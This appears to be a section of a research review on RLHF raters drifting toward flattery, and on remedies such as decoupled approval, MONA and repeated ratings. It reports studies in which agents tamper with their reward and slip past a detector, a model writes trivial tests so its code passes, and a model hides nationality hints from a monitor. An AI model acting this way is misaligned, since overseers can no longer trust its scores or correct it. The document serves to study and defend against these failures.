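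AI judges can also be sycophantic. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 15 language models to choose between two replies, then pressed them to change their choice. The 13 models with usable results gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. A judge that gives its verdict in one pass would not normally face such pressure, but the reply it is judging could include some, and training could then favour replies that include it.

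Asking people to explain their choices may not be a reliable check either. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI replies and sometimes showed them the rejected reply as if they had picked it. People missed the swap in 91% of 200 such trials, and often gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

Standard tests of a reward model can miss faulty ratings too. When Wu reversed a random 10% of the preferences used in training, the model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points. When Wu reversed half of them, using the model to pick the best of many replies worked no better than picking at random, although the model's scores for its picks kept rising as it had more replies to choose from. A shared drift in raters' taste may be even harder to notice than random errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that testing a reward model on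 new ratings from the same group cannot reveal a bias that the whole group shares.

Williams and colleagues' judge filters and added safety data also gave only partial protection.

### Independent, blind and rotated raters

A developer could break the link between approval and reward by stopping the assistant from adapting to thanks and thumbs-up. The assistant could still remember that the woman writes short stories, but it would not become warmer when she approved of warmth. Users might miss the personal touch. There seems to be no published test of this approach.

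Alternatively, the developer could rely on independent raters who don't use the product and so have less chance to get used to its flattery. Meta partly did this when it gave users' reactions less influence than annotators' choices.

Hiding which version produced a reply prevents raters from scoring the new version higher just because they expect an improvement. But it doesn't remove preferences they have already acquired, and a distinctive style can reveal which version they are rating.

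Rotating raters limits how long each one is exposed to a system. Like context swapping, though, it helps less if every system changes people's preferences in similar ways. A new annotator who uses a flattering chatbot at home may already have the same altered preferences as the person they replace.

Rotating raters can also discard useful experience. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), an annotator rated some images again after six months and had become more critical of errors in how they represented people. The researchers think this annotator had learned to judge better. A developer who replaced every rater after a few months would lose such improvements along with any harmful drift.

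### Training that gives no credit for changing raters

Even if a system's outputs change its raters, training need not reward those outputs. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, considered an assistant that could learn to make its user easier to satisfy. To counter this, they propose getting feedback on a different action from the one the system takes.

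In each situation, the system draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, $a$, and asks a person to rate the other, $k$. Only the rated action affects training:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

where $\tilde d$ is the rating, including any distortion that $a$ caused, and $s$ is the situation.

This example uses invented numbers to show when the method works. Suppose the woman would rate an honest comment 7 and a flattering one 6, but reading flattery raises her next rating by 3 points. The assistant sends each kind half the time.

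| What flattery does to her ratings | Average for honest comments | Average for flattering comments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, and it lifts her rating of the comment she has just read | 7 | 9 |
| Decoupled approval, and it lifts her rating of any comment | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Decoupled approval, and it lifts only her ratings of flattery | 7 | 7.5 |

Decoupling works when flattery only puts her in a good mood, because her ratings of both kinds of comment then rise equally. It fails in the last row, where flattery makes her like flattery more, which is the change that matters most for the loop. Uesato and colleagues assume in their proof that any distortion affects all ratings equally, and they acknowledge that this is too strong for many real situations.

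They tested the method in a virtual world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored the feedback, so an agent could raise its score by moving a block.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average reward from apples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty when a detector noticed tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of each action, without decoupling | 18% | 13.4 |
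| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from rewarding each action separately, so the agent gained nothing by preparing to tamper later. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The detector failed because the agent learned ways of moving the blocks that the detector missed.

The approval came from a network already trained to do the task well, and training ran for roughly 100 million steps. People could not give that much feedback, and would find it harder to judge actions that nobody had carried out.

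Later researchers kept the idea of judging single actions. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) argues that rating an assistant's individual actions, instead of the user's overall satisfaction, removes the reward for changing the user's later preferences, although the actions could still change them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) compares decoupled approval with related proposals, such as learning a model of a person's preferences once and then freezing it. It cautions that removing an incentive to influence something isn't enough if that thing is unstable. A rater who drifts through exposure alone is unstable in this sense.

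### Rewarding each step by what an overseer expects

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied the approach to language models. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a step credit for the rewards that come after it. MONA scores each step only by

$$r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is its immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful the step will be later. The system can therefore learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

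In one experiment, a model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. It scored well on its own tests and badly on a hidden, more thorough set. A model trained with MONA on the same rewards scored worse on its own tests but better on the hidden ones. Of the experiments in this section, this one is the closest to a system changing its raters, because the model influenced the standard by which it was later judged.

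In another test, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to decide on each loan. The researchers made up data in which nationality always predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed this. The MONA model did about as well as was possible without using nationality.

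The hidden hints returned when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model finished the task. They therefore object to using hindsight feedback for very capable future systems. An overseer who sees a good result may reward a step without understanding why it worked.

Hindsight and MONA address different problems. Hindsight helps when a single reply misleads the person who rates it. MONA cannot prevent that, as its inventors acknowledge, and a system trained with it still has an incentive to persuade the overseer that its current step is good. But if an assistant flattered the woman in spring because that would raise its ratings in autumn, MONA would remove the credit for the autumn ratings, whereas hindsight might increase it.

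MONA also rules out good strategies that no overseer could foresee, and Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for current systems. Their language-model tests had only two steps and no human raters. A company could undo the benefit by keeping the most popular of several MONA-trained assistants, as in population-based training.

### Measuring whether raters have changed

A developer can check whether raters have changed by having people re-rate a fixed set of replies at intervals. Exam boards do something similar. NAEP, the national assessment of American school pupils, uses answers from earlier years to qualify its scorers and check that they mark as consistently as before. NCES, the government agency that publishes its results, reports how often the old and new scores agree exactly and two other measures of agreement.

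The choice of items affects the results. Donoghue and Sgammato, in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, describe sets with equal numbers of answers at each score and sets that match the original mix. According to *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022), common statistics can mislead unless researchers reweight such samples. For example, if a developer selected only replies that raters had approved the first time, approval would probably fall the next time even if nobody's standards had changed, because some of the first approvals were due to chance.

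AI researchers sometimes repeat ratings too, but usually on a small scale. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. Their slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the strong ones. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) hid 80 repeated items among those that two annotators labelled. One annotator changed 19 labels and the other changed 13, but neither moved reliably towards or away from the label "annoying".

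Most data sets used to train chatbots do not include repeat ratings of the same item by the same annotator, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In one that does, an annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. The paper suggests repeating a small subset of items to keep costs down.

Repeated ratings can reveal a change but not its cause. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) identified 18 people whose accuracy at labelling images fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a single session. The images weren't trying to please anyone, so fatigue or boredom is a likelier explanation. A developer therefore also needs people who don't use the system to rate the same items at the same times. The estimated effect is

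$$(\text{users after} - \text{users before}) - (\text{others after} - \text{others before})$$

If users' approval of the flattering items rises from 60% to 68% and the other group's rises from 60% to 63%, the estimated effect is five percentage points. Random assignment makes it much safer to attribute the effect to the system. Adding blunt items would show whether the users had come to prefer flattery or had become more lenient about everything.

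A five-point shift in raters' choices could have a large effect on training. Suppose the share of people who choose a flattering reply over an honest one rises from 60% to 65%. A reward model that fits those choices exactly will widen the gap between the two replies' scores by about 0.21. By the formula in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, the wider gap multiplies a fully optimised policy's odds of giving the flattering reply by $e^{0.21/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the odds rise about eightfold. Real training usually stops short of full optimisation.

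Detecting such a shift takes many ratings. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in approval from 60% to 65%, at the usual 5% significance level, each wave needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.65 \times 0.35)}{(0.65 - 0.60)^2} \approx 1{,}470$$

independent ratings. A check with 200 items, each rated once per wave, would detect the rise only about 18% of the time. Adding a comparison group whose approval stays at 60% raises the requirement to about 2,970 ratings per group in each wave, because chance also affects the second group's results.

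Having the same people rate the same items again reduces the number of ratings needed, because each person serves as their own comparison. If 10% of verdicts change to approval and 5% change the other way, about 470 repeated ratings are enough. If those rates are 15% and 10%, about 780 are needed, and both totals are still well over 200.

Ratings from the same person, or from people who work under the same conditions, are not fully independent. If ratings come in groups of $m$ with a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, the required number of ratings grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, who provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Much less information is lost if the correlation exists only within each person's ratings. With the same correlation,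 300 annotators could provide the equivalent of 1,470 independent ratings by each rating nine fixed items per wave. A developer could hide these items among the annotators' normal work.
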